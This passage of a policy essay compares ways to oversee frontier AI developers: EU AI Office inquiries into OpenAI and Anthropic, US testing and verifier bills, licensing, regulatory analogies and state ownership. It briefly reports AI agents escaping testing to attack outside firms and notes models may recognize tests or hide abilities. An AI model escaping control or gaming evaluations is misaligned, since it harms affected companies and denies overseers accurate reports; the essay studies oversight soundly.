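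The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing, either from the scientific panel or through an open call. The developer can object but has no veto. To judge an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared owners, managers and staff, and any contract with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Automatic disqualification would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best, since several leading evaluators work under contract with OpenAI or Anthropic.

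The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and it has made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the AI Act. This emergency power would not cover a dangerous model whose developer appeared to have followed the rules. In that case, the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and then ask for changes.

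### Four months of questions

Before August, the Commission could examine a model only if the developer invited it to. In May 2026, after four or five meetings with Anthropic, it still had no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The British institute, which has no legal powers, had already tested the model.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

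In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks, and on 6 November it followed up by asking both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as saying that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A duty to report can't reveal incidents that the developer hasn't noticed.

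The Commission had the companies' replies by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the answers, so it has apparently not yet used its power to test a model. If proceedings begin in January, they will start six months after the attack on Hugging Face, and the companies may by then be working with considerably more capable models.

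Limited staff may be one reason for the slow pace. The Commission planned for about 140 people when it set up the AI Office in 2024, and it reported more than 125 in 2025. Many of them are lawyers and policy officials, or promote the European AI industry, which leaves far fewer who can test a frontier model. etailment reports that the Commission is also still building its own secure test environments.

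The law may be a bigger obstacle, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market, and the models that attacked outside companies were still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official answers that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. KultureGeek adds another argument for the Commission, which is that Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of developing a model as well as of selling it. The official's reading would leave a large gap, because the AI Office could act on an internal model only after it had escaped, and METR's research suggests that internal models can be dangerous well before that.

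A decision against either company would also be politically damaging. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission has sometimes resisted such pressure. In July, it fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: compulsory tests without a pass mark

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would assign the testing to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design nuclear weapons and have experience with secret work.

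The department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and architecture details. The department would test for loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries and attempts by an AI system to deceive its makers or operators. Its testing methods would have to match or exceed those that real attackers are likely to use. Where feasible, the programme would also arrange independent third-party assessments. Each developer would receive a formal report on the risks.

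A company that did not comply could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. To comply, a company only has to take part and supply information. The bill sets no safety standard, so a developer could release a system the day after receiving an alarming report. It also does not restrict internal use, because it defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the company.

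The results would instead help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent form of oversight, which could include licences. It would also have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if this seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". These would be options for Congress to consider, as the bill itself gives nobody the power to take over a company.

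The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new money, and argues that compulsory disclosure backed by fines is already regulation and would certainly lead to more. The American centre's experience suggests that an agency without money is more likely to do too little than too much. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* (2025) shows no action since the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced.

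### The FRONTIER Act: private verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the safety provisions of the Great American AI Act, a draft that was split into 11 bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party. Under U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties increase with its size.

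| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register with the government |
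| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence, for example if a verifier lost its independence from the AI industry. Verifiers would see unredacted documents and have access to staff and systems. They would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. They would cover internal models as well as released ones.

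Unlike California's law, the bill sets a target for reducing catastrophic risk. A verifier must judge whether the developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh what remains. This goes further than checking that a company followed its own framework, but it depends on estimates of risk and benefit that nobody knows how to make well. A developer that expected its model to cure diseases could use the standard to justify a considerable risk of disaster.

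The power to stop a model belongs to the Secretary of Commerce. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains how it would work:

1. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without such a warning.
2. On a preliminary determination, the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first.
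3. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court.
5. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so deliberately is a crime.

A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Hugging Face attack did much less damage than that. It would have counted as a loss of control, so OpenAI would have had to report it, but the Secretary could have stopped the models only by finding that they posed a catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their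 safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This seems right, because even if a verifier reported the same weakness every six months, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order until the danger was immediate.

The Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers train dangerous models with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it. The emergency order would be the only way any federal official could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This could prevent a repeat of June's improvised export controls on Mythos and Fable, but it would leave no alternative if the Secretary refused to act. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on catastrophic risk and audits, including the audit Illinois requires.

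*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The midterm elections then gave Democrats majorities in both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of recursive self-improvement. The present Congress ends in early January, so she will probably have to reintroduce the bill.

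### What developers have asked for

Some developers once wanted a stronger agency than either bill would create. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Microsoft published a similar proposal that month. Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

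Anthropic focused on disclosure, proposing in July 2025 that the largest developers be required to publish their safety frameworks and a system card for each model, and that lying about compliance be illegal. Its June 2026 proposal added a published review by an outside evaluator. These measures would give a regulator better evidence, but a law that lets a regulator block a release must also specify how much danger justifies doing so.

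Virkkunen told reporters that companies' warnings about their own products might be marketing, but that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, cash.ch reports. This approach works only while companies are candid, and it might discourage them from issuing warnings.

Senators have also discussed letting the federal government block model releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that combines this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would override state laws.

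### The argument for a licence

Under the FRONTIER Act a developer may proceed unless the government shows an imminent danger. A licensing requirement would instead make the developer show that its model was safe enough before releasing it. The argument for a licence has five premises.

1. A frontier model can seriously harm people who never chose to use it.
2. The developer would bear only part of that harm and could lose business by waiting, so it will sometimes release a model too early.
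3. Lawsuits and fines come too late, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and some harm is irreversible.
4. Tests before release can reveal enough about the danger to guide a decision.
5. An agency would decide better than the developer does, even allowing for its delays and mistakes.

The summer's attacks support the first premise, though the damage was far from catastrophic. Competition makes the second plausible. Companies sometimes hold back, but outsiders can't tell how often they should have. The third premise is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes, since nobody can recall the copies. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, so a power to recall such models might be enough. But a licence for release comes too late if a model is already dangerous inside the company.

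The fourth premise is weaker, because a model may recognize a test or hide its abilities. Supporters of a licence can reply that unreliable tests are a reason for caution. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, the developer hasn't shown that it is, and the model stays off the market. But this would deny people the benefits of harmless models, possibly for years.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. One objection is that an agency would be too slow. The Commission's four months of questions support this objection, and a model that waits half a year for approval may be out of date by the time it is released. However, more funding can speed up reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration reviewed new medicines much faster after 1992, when Congress let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. A licensing agency for AI could do the same, as long as the fee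 didn't depend on the decision.

Fees would also help with the shortage of expertise, but only partly, because an agency would still compete for staff with companies that can offer shares as well as salaries. It could use outside evaluators, as the Commission is allowed to, but would still need enough experts of its own to judge their work.

Another objection is that licences protect the companies that already have them. President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded rules that would ruin them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. How much a bill favours them depends largely on its details. The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duty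 for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no such tiers and treats anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. A start-up that adapted a large open model could therefore face the same minimum fine as OpenAI.

An administration could also use licensing to reward its friends and punish critics. June's export controls on two Anthropic models make this a realistic worry. Written findings, expiry dates and court review, as in the FRONTIER Act, would make it harder to punish a company without evidence. These safeguards would do much less to stop an agency from ignoring a danger at a favoured company, because American courts rarely force an agency to use a power it has chosen not to use.

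### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the power that supporters of a licence want for AI. No new type of airliner may carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. Yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, and two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high.

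The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing selected and paid about 1,500 of these employees, and just over 40 FAA officials oversaw them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during the aircraft's development without properly informing the FAA. In a settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided what training airline pilots would need. An agency that relies on a company's own experts can easily miss a change like the one to MCAS.

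But deception doesn't explain everything. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if Boeing didn't fix the fault. The FAA told pilots how to respond to it and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The agency had the legal power to ground the MAX, but did so only three days after the second crash, when China, the EU and many other countries had already grounded it with less information.

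A few weeks before the first crash, Congress had increased the FAA's dependence on manufacturers by passing a law that encouraged the agency to delegate more work. The industry had lobbied for the law. Congress tightened the rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and manufacturers face fines for interfering with their work. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates decisions on critical systems.

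These reforms did not solve the problem quickly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had failed to replace four bolts. A month later, experts reported in a review ordered by Congress that Boeing's arrangements still left room for retaliation against employees who did safety work for the FAA. The FAA then used powers it had been slow to use before, limiting Boeing's production and sending more inspectors to its factories.

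An AI agency with a few dozen specialists would face the same pressure to let developers certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would at least work for separate organizations, though the developer would still choose among them. The MAX case also supports having more than one regulator, because foreign authorities acted when the FAA hesitated. The European AI Office could likewise act when American regulators hesitate over an AI model, if its staff could judge the model without American help.

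### Examiners inside the banks

The position of bank examiners is closer to METR's at Anthropic. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) supervises several of the largest American banks, and for years many of its examiners worked in the banks' offices. They saw confidential records and spoke to managers every day. Unlike METR, they belonged to a system that could order a bank to change its behaviour.

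This did not prevent the crisis of 2008. Citigroup, one of the banks the New York Fed supervised, needed $45 billion of public capital that year. A Federal Reserve review in 2009 found that Citigroup's examiners were experienced and numerous enough, but had not made sure the bank fixed the problems they identified. A lack of access or expertise was therefore not the main problem.

The New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, what had gone wrong. Beim interviewed about two dozen people and described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Teams weakened their findings until everyone could agree on them. One employee told him they saw capture set in within three weeks on the job.

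Beim recommended hiring people who would speak up. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She says her superiors pressed her to change this finding and fired her after seven months because she refused. Segarra had secretly recorded meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. The New York Fed denied firing her over her findings, and a court rejected her lawsuit without deciding whether she was right about Goldman. As with the researchers OpenAI fired, outsiders can't be sure what happened, but her colleagues could easily have concluded that agreeing was safer.

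The Federal Reserve made two main changes. It gave a committee led from Washington more control over how the largest banks were supervised, so that the people who met a bank's managers every day no longer made the final decisions. It also moved examiners between banks more often and, in 2016, put more of its senior examiners under a one-year ban on working for a bank they had supervised.

Moving examiners can disrupt supervision. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that staff turnover after a 2011 reorganization was one reason the New York Fed never examined the JPMorgan office that lost about $6 billion in 2012, although it had planned to. Frequent rotation would be even more disruptive in AI, where a new evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems. Evaluators could copy the other reform with less disruption by having colleagues who never work at the company review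 the team's findings and decide what to publish.

### The six answers

| Question | European AI Office | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | The Commission, for its own tests | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | The EU budget | The developer |
| What may it see? | Whatever the test requires, up to employee-level access and the weights | Unredacted documents, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary |
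| Who decides what is published? | The Commission, which must protect business secrets | The developer publishes its annual audit with redactions it must justify; verifiers report to the Under Secretary |
| Who can stop a model? | The Commission, for the European market | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | The EU's courts and the European Parliament | The Under Secretary, who can revoke licences; courts and Congress oversee the Secretary's orders |

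In both systems a developer can challenge an order in court, but challenging a failure to issue one is much harder. The FAA's delay in grounding the Boeing 737 MAX shows how serious such a failure can be. A verifier under the FRONTIER Act must warn the Secretary within 72 hours, but the sponsors' summary includes no deadline for a reply. Congress could require the Secretary to answer each warning in writing within a few days and send Congress a copy of the answer.

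## Government shares in AI companies

A government that owns part of an AI company can try to influence it as a shareholder instead of giving it orders as a regulator. In 2026 President Trump, Senator Bernie Sanders and OpenAI discussed such ownership, mostly as a way to share AI's profits with the public. Only Sanders's plan would also give the government a large say in what the companies do. By December the federal government had stakes in 41 businesses, by the Cato Institute's count (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*), but apparently in none of the leading AI developers.

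### Sharing the profits and controlling the conduct

Supporters of public ownership want ordinary people to receive part of AI's profits and want democratic control over AI companies. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) praises both goals but prefers another way to reach them. A government can achieve one goal without the other because they depend on different rights.

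| Right | What it gives the owner | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | A part of the profits the company pays out | Profit |
| Votes | A say in electing directors and in major changes such as mergers | Control, if the stake is large |
| Board seats | A vote on the company's strategy, and the papers directors receive | Control |
| Veto share ("golden share") | Power to block certain decisions agreed in advance, however small the stake | Control |
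| Information rights | Documents or briefings that ordinary shareholders don't get | Control |

A company's managers decide whether to release a model, and its directors can overrule them. Shareholders do not normally vote on the decision. A government with 5% of the votes and no seat on the board might therefore learn about a dangerous model no earlier than the public does.

A golden share, which lets its holder veto some corporate decisions, could do more for safety than a much larger ordinary holding. The Trump administration has one in U.S. Steel. A similar share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of any model above an agreed level of danger. This would work much like a licence, but would apply only to companies that had issued such a share.

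### Sanders's plan for half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. Under the bill, large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in newly issued shares. A company with 100 million shares would give the Treasury another 100 million, so the government would own half the company. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake as before.

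The company would have to do this for every class of share, so founders could not keep control through a class with extra votes. Whenever it issued more shares, for example to employees, the government would receive enough new shares to match them.

The tax would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robotics. It would cover Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other lines of business, such as Google, would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

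A seven-member commission would hold the voting rights. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Commissioners could not own shares in an AI company or work for one within five years of leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court's *Slaughter* decision may weaken that protection.

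Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion. Congress could spend 5% of its value each year, or roughly $350 billion, on direct payments and services such as health care, education and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, puts the initial payment at more than $1,000 per person.

This money may not exist, because Sanders expects it to come from dividends and has acknowledged that many AI firms are unprofitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The other shareholders would receive the same dividends as the government, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders replies that the public cannot lose because it pays nothing for the shares: "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Fortune,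 2026). But if Congress funded housing or health programmes with this income, people who relied on them could still lose out if dividends fell.

The bill gives the commission some influence over safety. The commission must promote five goals: public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its representatives on a company's board could put these goals ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so. However, the bill requires no tests, sets no safety standard and gives the commission no separate power to stop a model.

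Sanders wrote in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that equal representation on each board would let the government block harmful decisions. Half the seats would be enough to block a release that needed the board's approval. But if managers could release a model without that approval, a motion to stop them would need a majority, and a tied vote would let the release go ahead. The commission might win more than half the seats, because the bill requires it to elect as many directors as its shares allow and other shareholders rarely all vote the same way. Requiring the board's approval for every frontier release would be more reliable.

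TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing. Sanders will probably have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, and President Trump could veto it.

### OpenAI's 5%, Trump's remarks and the Intel deal

OpenAI has promoted a much smaller public stake. Altman first suggested one to the Trump administration in early 2025, and OpenAI would donate the shares, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth of AI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported on 2 July that talks about the 5% stake were at an early stage.

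A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion, and $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was seeking by the autumn. Altman also suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). No agreement seems to have followed by early December.

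Anthropic has supported the idea of national funds with stakes in AI. But a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed government ownership with the administration, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Trump has said several times that the US government might invest in AI companies, but he has not announced a plan. In June he said that public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (AP, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI*, 2026). When TIME asked him about OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). In the same interview he firmly rejected nationalizing the leading laboratories (TGCOM24, *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno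 gola a Donald Trump*).

His advisers disagree about what to do with any shares. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them towards investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Bessent's plan could share the profits without leaving the government as a large shareholder, so it would conflict less with the government's role as regulator.

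In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia. On 1 December White House officials said people should take the idea seriously, though Trump had not yet raised it with the company, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). Bessent objected that Nvidia does not need government aid.

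The government's investment in Intel is an example of a completed deal. In August 2025 the government agreed to provide $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) breaks this down into $5.7 billion in grants that the government had awarded but not paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure chips. The government received no board seat. Intel also announced that the government would have no information rights and would vote with the board, with limited exceptions. Trump says the deal has already earned $60 billion, presumably because Intel's share price has risen. On the same terms, a stake in OpenAI could be very profitable without giving the government any information about OpenAI's models.

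### What a delay costs a part-owner

A government that owns shares in a developer may lose money by regulating it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company worth $1 trillion wants to release a new model. An immediate release has a 2% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage to the public, an expected harm of $20 billion. A three-month delay would give the company time to remove the danger, but it would reduce the company's value by 5%, or $50 billion, because customers would sign contracts with competitors.

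| Government's share | Cost of the delay to the government | Expected harm avoided | Larger amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | $20 billion | Harm |
| 10% | $5 billion | $20 billion | Harm |
| 50% | $25 billion | $20 billion | Cost of the delay |

An official with a legal duty to stop dangerous models should order the delay in all three cases if the danger meets the legal standard, because the duty does not depend on the size of the government's holding. But evidence about frontier models is often unclear, and an official who expects to lose $25 billion of public money has a reason to decide that the evidence falls short. In this example, the temptation begins at a 40% share, and it would begin at a smaller share if the delay cost more or the danger looked smaller.

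The government has a financial interest in AI companies even without owning shares, because it taxes their profits. If the lost $50 billion represents after-tax profits, and those profits would have been taxed at the full federal rate of 21%, the Treasury would also lose about $13 billion in tax. A 5% stake adds fairly little to its total loss. The stake may still add to the political pressure, since the public can follow a share price every day but cannot see the tax a company would have paid in later years.

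Under Sanders's plan the cost could be well below $25 billion, because the fund would own half of the competitors too. The fund would lose money only if customers stopped buying or switched to companies outside it, for example in China. A common owner would also have less reason than any single company to race. American Action Forum, a policy institute, sees common ownership as a danger to competition, since government directors with the same goals at every rival would tend to vote alike. It doubts that anyone could enforce the bill's ban on using the shares to coordinate competitors. The ban could also harm safety, because a company might invoke it if the commission tried to slow all developers at once.

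The conflict of interest also applies to decisions other than releases. The government sets export controls on Nvidia's chips, so as a shareholder it would profit from relaxing them. Officials can also raise the value of a holding just by talking about it. Nvidia's shares rose nearly 5% after the White House's remarks, according to NDTV Profit's *'Should Take Seriously'*. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, which favours free markets, compares the government to a referee with "a personal stake in the teams".

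Separating share ownership from oversight would help, but the Commerce Department, which houses the American testing centre, also made the Intel investment. If it held shares in OpenAI too and the FRONTIER Act became law, the Secretary of Commerce could be responsible both for those shares and for an order that reduced their value.

### Objections and replies

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer opposes every form of state ownership of AI companies. He calls full ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft". He argues that companies in a market find out what works by trying different ideas, whereas officials who co-owned AI companies would have to decide which firms and technical methods deserved support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulations.

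The public could indeed share in the profits through taxes without giving officials influence over research. Thierer's argument is weaker against passive stakes of the same size in every large developer, because officials would not have to choose between technical methods. A government that wants to control dangerous models through general rules also needs a way to check whether companies obey them, which shares without information rights would not provide.

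In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), Mike Masnick criticizes OpenAI's 5% as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the company. He also asks how the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI companies fell in value. The Intel deal gives his suspicion some support, because Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive days before announcing it. But OpenAI had been promoting a public stake for more than a year. Sanders's bill answers more of Masnick's questions than Trump has, since it specifies who would hold the shares and what the money is for.

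Supporters of a large public stake cite the public's contribution to AI. The LPE Project, which publishes work on law and political economy, argues that the models would be worthless without the public's data, and that board seats would let the public block harmful decisions. *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, adds that executives who predict devastating job losses can hardly call partial nationalization unfair. It argues for a public stake above 50%, which leads towards full state ownership.

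Board seats would also give the public's representatives information they now lack. For example, a public director on the board committee that the White House accord requires could read the outside audit, ask the auditor what was missing and press the company to fix the problems.

But directors know only what managers and auditors tell them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it said he had not been consistently candid with the board. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said they had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. Altman returned within days, after most employees threatened to leave, so even a board majority may be unable to enforce its decision. The public would also hear little from its own directors. The commission would publish its votes every quarter, but its annual report on what it did in the boardroom could not reveal confidential information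 that might affect the share price, which could easily include a serious safety finding.

### The six answers

| Question | Sanders's bill | A small stake on Intel's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who pays? | Not specified; the fund pays only for the commission | Not specified |
| What may it see? | Nothing specified for an evaluator; public directors see what the board receives | Nothing beyond what other shareholders see |
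| Who decides what is published? | The commission for its own votes; otherwise the company | The company |
| Who can stop a model? | The company, whose board the public's directors might control | The company |
| Who holds the evaluator to account? | Not specified; the president can dismiss commissioners for misconduct | Not specified |

A government stake like the one in Intel changes none of the six answers. Sanders's bill changes who might stop a model, but it creates no evaluator, so it doesn't settle who would choose, pay or supervise one. If the commission's directors held enough board seats, they could make a company admit an outside evaluator and let it publish its findings. They would need technical staff to judge the evaluator's work, and the bill caps staff pay at a federal rate far below what AI companies offer.

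## Full state ownership of frontier developers

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would leave half of each large AI company in private hands. Other proposals would have the state own a frontier developer outright, so that no private shareholder could profit from an early release. No government had taken over a leading American developer by early December 2026, and President Trump has rejected the idea. But the United States has owned its nuclear weapons plants since the 1940s, and for most of that time nobody outside the responsible department checked their safety. Their history suggests a state-owned AI developer would still need an outside evaluator.

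### Four forms of ownership

The most direct form of state ownership is a takeover of existing companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to oligarchs. After some readers thought he wanted a bailout, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing, because the issue is sovereignty. The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make their support for a takeover conditional in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026).

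A second form is a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would be running one by 2027 or 2028, and compared it to the Manhattan Project. He thought the state might not buy the companies, and expected something closer to a joint venture or a defence contract. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reports that Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current path. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

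Under a "public option", the state would own one developer and let private ones continue. Schneier and Nathan Sanders's essay on *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026) recommends such "Public AI" as a complement to regulation. Switzerland has had a modest version since 2025, when its two federal institutes of technology released Apertus, a language model whose weights and training data anyone can inspect, though it was well behind the frontier. The business professor Kim Sung-jae, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, cites the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned electricity company, as a precedent for more public control of computing power, data and some AI models. A government that owned a developer would also have staff who had built large models, and the American testing centre has few of those. The public developer would have no power over the private ones.

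Public ownership is also easy to confuse with national control. Italy's Five Star Movement wants "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from the power of big technology companies. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) points out that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under Italian control.

The fourth form is an international body. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in 2017. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further and proposed a body that would be the only organization in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a ban on everyone else. CERN is an imperfect model for this, because its founding treaty rules out military work and requires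 it to make its results public, and a laboratory with the world's most capable AI could hardly publish everything.

CERN also had to decide who would judge its risks. When some people feared that its new particle collider might create dangerous black holes, a group made up mostly of CERN physicists concluded in 2008 that the collider was safe. Outside scientists who advise CERN's council then reviewed the report and agreed, but the member states had no separate body to ask.

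### The argument for taking control

Supporters of state ownership usually start with the profit motive. Schneier and Nathan Sanders write that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic feared what companies like Google would do with AI, but that market incentives turned both into that kind of company. A state could wait because it would have no investors to satisfy.

But states also race without a profit motive, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if all Western development moved into a single project. Rivalry between Western companies would end, but China might respond by combining its own projects and speeding up. A government that had justified the project by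 the need to beat China would also find it politically harder to pause. Competing companies have some reason to examine each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and a single project would lose that benefit.

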